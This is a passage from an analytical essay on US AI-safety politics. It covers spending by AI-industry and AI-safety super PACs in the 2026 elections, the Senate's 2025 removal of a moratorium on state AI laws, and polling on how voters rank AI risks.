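| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races then uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| New York's 12th district primary | About $8 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for him |

Stan cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White that counts only $79 million from AI super PACs in House and Senate races. Part of the difference is probably money for state contests, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on Florida's race for governor.

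Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most powerful AI models. He lost the June primary even though his side spent nearly twice as much, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. But a legislator considering a similar bill in another state may remember only that the RAISE Act's co-author faced an $8 million campaign and lost. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, accuses the network of trying to intimidate lawmakers out of taking political risks.

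The primary hurt Leading the Future as well. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million after its employees objected. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the network put $27.4 million into primaries because it thought money had more effect there. In the general election it mostly spent on safe seats. A week before that election, Sledge calculated that 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

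On 3 November the Democrats won control of Congress. In South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Committees linked to Leading the Future had spent more than $4 million on Graham. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, the legislators behind the main AI laws in Colorado and California, won House seats with Public First's help.

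These results are weak evidence that voters punished the AI industry's candidates. Democrats won almost everywhere, including in Texas, where Elon Musk had spent about $224 million on Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Graham might have lost without any argument about AI. Public First also backed losing candidates. It spent $960,000 in a primary on Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who then lost to a Democrat in a district redrawn to favour Republicans (White 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

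Leading the Future's 41 winners are also weak evidence of its power, because most of them would have won anyway. White thinks committees like these give small sums to near-certain winners to buy loyalty and improve their own win rates. But the money probably doesn't buy loyalty. Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, accepted the network's help and then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails on AI.

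The industry's stronger advantage is that stopping a law is easier than passing one. A federal safety law needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so 41 senators can usually block it. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed to the 60-vote threshold after the election. Conservative lawyers rarely faced this problem because they could bring a client's case to court, where they needed only five justices, and they often wanted those justices to strike a rule down.

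AI safety now has rich backers, and Public First says it outspent its rival, Leading the Future. Conservative lawyers also eventually defeated race-conscious admissions even though much of big business opposed them. But one of AI safety's backers, Anthropic, sells AI and could gain from rules that its smaller competitors would find harder to meet. It therefore has a stake in the outcome, as the business donors to the first conservative law firms did. Safety research is also close to the industry, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that AI companies increasingly do the work themselves. Public First would show its independence if it campaigned for a rule that Anthropic opposed. Votes on a national AI law in the next Congress will show whether the members Leading the Future helped vote differently from similar members it ignored.

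### A party and a permanent office

The legal movement also began without a political party committed to its cause. The Republican platform called for anti-abortion judges only around 1980, and by 2016 a Republican candidate for president had to show conservatives a list of acceptable judges. Neither party has yet made a comparable promise about AI catastrophe.

The Democrats are closer to one than they were a year ago. Miller and colleagues report that after the election Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, said the new majority must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas. But most Democrats campaigned on data centres and the power of technology companies, and both can lead to policies that do little about catastrophic risk. In the spring, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez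 released a bill called the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* said the populist moment was not working out quite as safety advocates had hoped. A halt to building data centres would probably slow the training of larger models, but it would not by itself make anyone test the models that already exist.

Some politicians have shown signs of interest in the larger danger. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, mentioned human extinction after winning his race, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded Public First, expects politicians of both parties to be critical of the technology by 2028, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. An early test of his prediction will come in 2027,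 when Democratic committee chairs choose between required safety testing and limits on data centres. The two parties' 2028 platforms will also be a fair test.

Even winning over one party might not be enough. A bare majority of senators can now confirm a Supreme Court justice, but Democrats will still need several Republican senators to pass a law, and a Republican president can veto it. If AI safety became a purely Democratic cause, it could be harder to turn into law.

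AI policy also has no lifetime office like a federal judgeship. Barrett was 48 when she joined the Supreme Court and may well serve for thirty years, while the people who run the federal AI testing centre can lose their influence whenever the presidency changes hands. A statute is probably the nearest equivalent. California's SB 53 will still bind AI companies after Gavin Newsom, who signed it, leaves office in January 2027. But a law written for the systems of 2025 may suit those of 2030 poorly, whereas a judge can apply the same philosophy to each new case. Researchers could judge how much durability matters here by tracking the rules and agencies set up since 2023 through several changes of government and seeing which survive in a useful form.

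### The vote on state AI laws

Congress can also override state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea the year before. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the clause to federal money for AI and rural broadband.

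Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* counts 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the ban's opponents. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) adds more than 100 consumer and children's groups, and the Heritage Foundation also opposed it. Even so, the Republicans seemed to have the votes to pass it on the morning of Monday 30 June. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the ban's loudest Republican critic, had just agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt some child-safety laws.

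Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, in The Verge, reconstructs the following day. At eight that morning, Mike Davis, who now advises the White House on judges, rang Steve Bannon and asked for the first hour of his programme. By Davis's count, 3,000 people then contacted their senators 9,000 times. Off the air, Bannon rang Blackburn and promised his audience's support if she abandoned the deal, while Davis urged Trump's staff to keep the president out of it. AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* reports that Davis also texted Trump himself. Blackburn dropped the compromise that evening. She, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul sided with the Democrats, which split the Senate about 50–50 until Susan Collins joined them. At 4:24 the next morning, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery's log (2025).

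The lopsided vote exaggerates the opposition to the provision. The outcome depended on about four Republicans, and most of the others gave up only after the result was clear and Trump had stayed silent. Even Cruz, whose provision it was, voted to remove it.

There is a good case that public opposition defeated the ban. Governors and attorneys general had objected for weeks without changing enough votes, and the ban collapsed within a day of Bannon's broadcast. Even if every call went to a Republican, each Republican senator received only about 170 on average, but Republicans could assume that the callers voted in primaries. The only senator who voted to keep the ban, Thom Tillis, had just announced that he would not run again, which is weak evidence that the others were afraid of voters.

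The events of that day support the case for insiders just as much. Advocacy groups had read the compromise closely and argued that a loophole would undo Tennessee's protections for children and artists, which mattered greatly to Senator Blackburn, whose state includes Nashville. They had also warned that states that regulated AI would risk their share of $42 billion in broadband money, far more than the $500 million meant for AI. Hardly any of Bannon's listeners could have asked Trump to stay quiet. Cruz said afterwards that the deal would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, and blamed "outside interests", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

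All of these witnesses have a motive. Bannon and Davis wanted credit, and Cruz wanted somebody to blame. Blackburn's office disputes that Bannon talked her out of the compromise. The public and private calls also came on the same day, so their effects are very hard to separate. Most likely, insiders found the weak point and chose the moment, and senators listened because they believed many voters agreed. Blackburn's records from that Monday would help settle the question, especially if they showed whether she changed her mind before or after the calls came in. Call logs from other Republican offices would also help if they showed that the senators who heard from the most constituents moved first.

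Organised AI safety groups seem to have played a small part. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Nguyen that events had gone basically as Bannon and Davis described. Leicht writes that the contribution of the protest group PauseAI "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's. So the field's biggest federal success came from people it had neither trained nor paid, who argued on grounds such as child safety, copyright and states' rights.

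Opponents of the ban won again later in 2025, when congressional leaders left a similar provision out of the annual defence bill, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*. Trump then signed an executive order that told his attorney general to challenge state AI laws and threatened broadband funding for states that had them. Popular opposition had stopped Congress twice, but it did not stop the president from acting alone.

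### Where extinction ranks

Americans have become much more hostile to AI. In NBC's exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan.

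Hardly any of this hostility seems to be about extinction. Transformer reports that in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked relatively high. Seismic also found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, but few women work in AI safety, particularly in technical jobs. A movement that recruits mostly from its own circle is likely to miss some of the people who are already worried.

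A low rank doesn't necessarily mean indifference. Someone who rates her worry about losing her job at nine out of ten and about extinction at seven will rank extinction lower. McCoy says that people who talk about jobs may well "believe in Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. The exit-poll figure of 56 per cent could overstate the worry about extinction, because it combines AI with data centres, so a voter angry about her electricity bill would give the same answer as one afraid of losing control of machines.

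Transformer infers from Seismic's ranking that extinction risk can get on the agenda only through a coalition. Leicht expects such a coalition to forget about extinction risk. The history of the legal movement gives some support to both views. Property-rights lawyers gained from Ronald Reagan's victory although few of his voters cared about California's beaches. Voters in 2026, however, do have views on AI, and politicians can satisfy them by restricting data centres without regulating the models.

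Pollsters could measure voters' support for AI safety policies by asking people to choose between two candidates, one who promises to limit data centres and one who promises to require companies to pass safety tests before releasing a model. They would vary the candidates' parties and other positions at random. If the promise of tests won about as many votes as the promise of limits, politicians could adopt the safety groups' policies without losing support. If it won almost none, the groups would depend on officials willing to act without much pressure from voters, as they mostly have until now.
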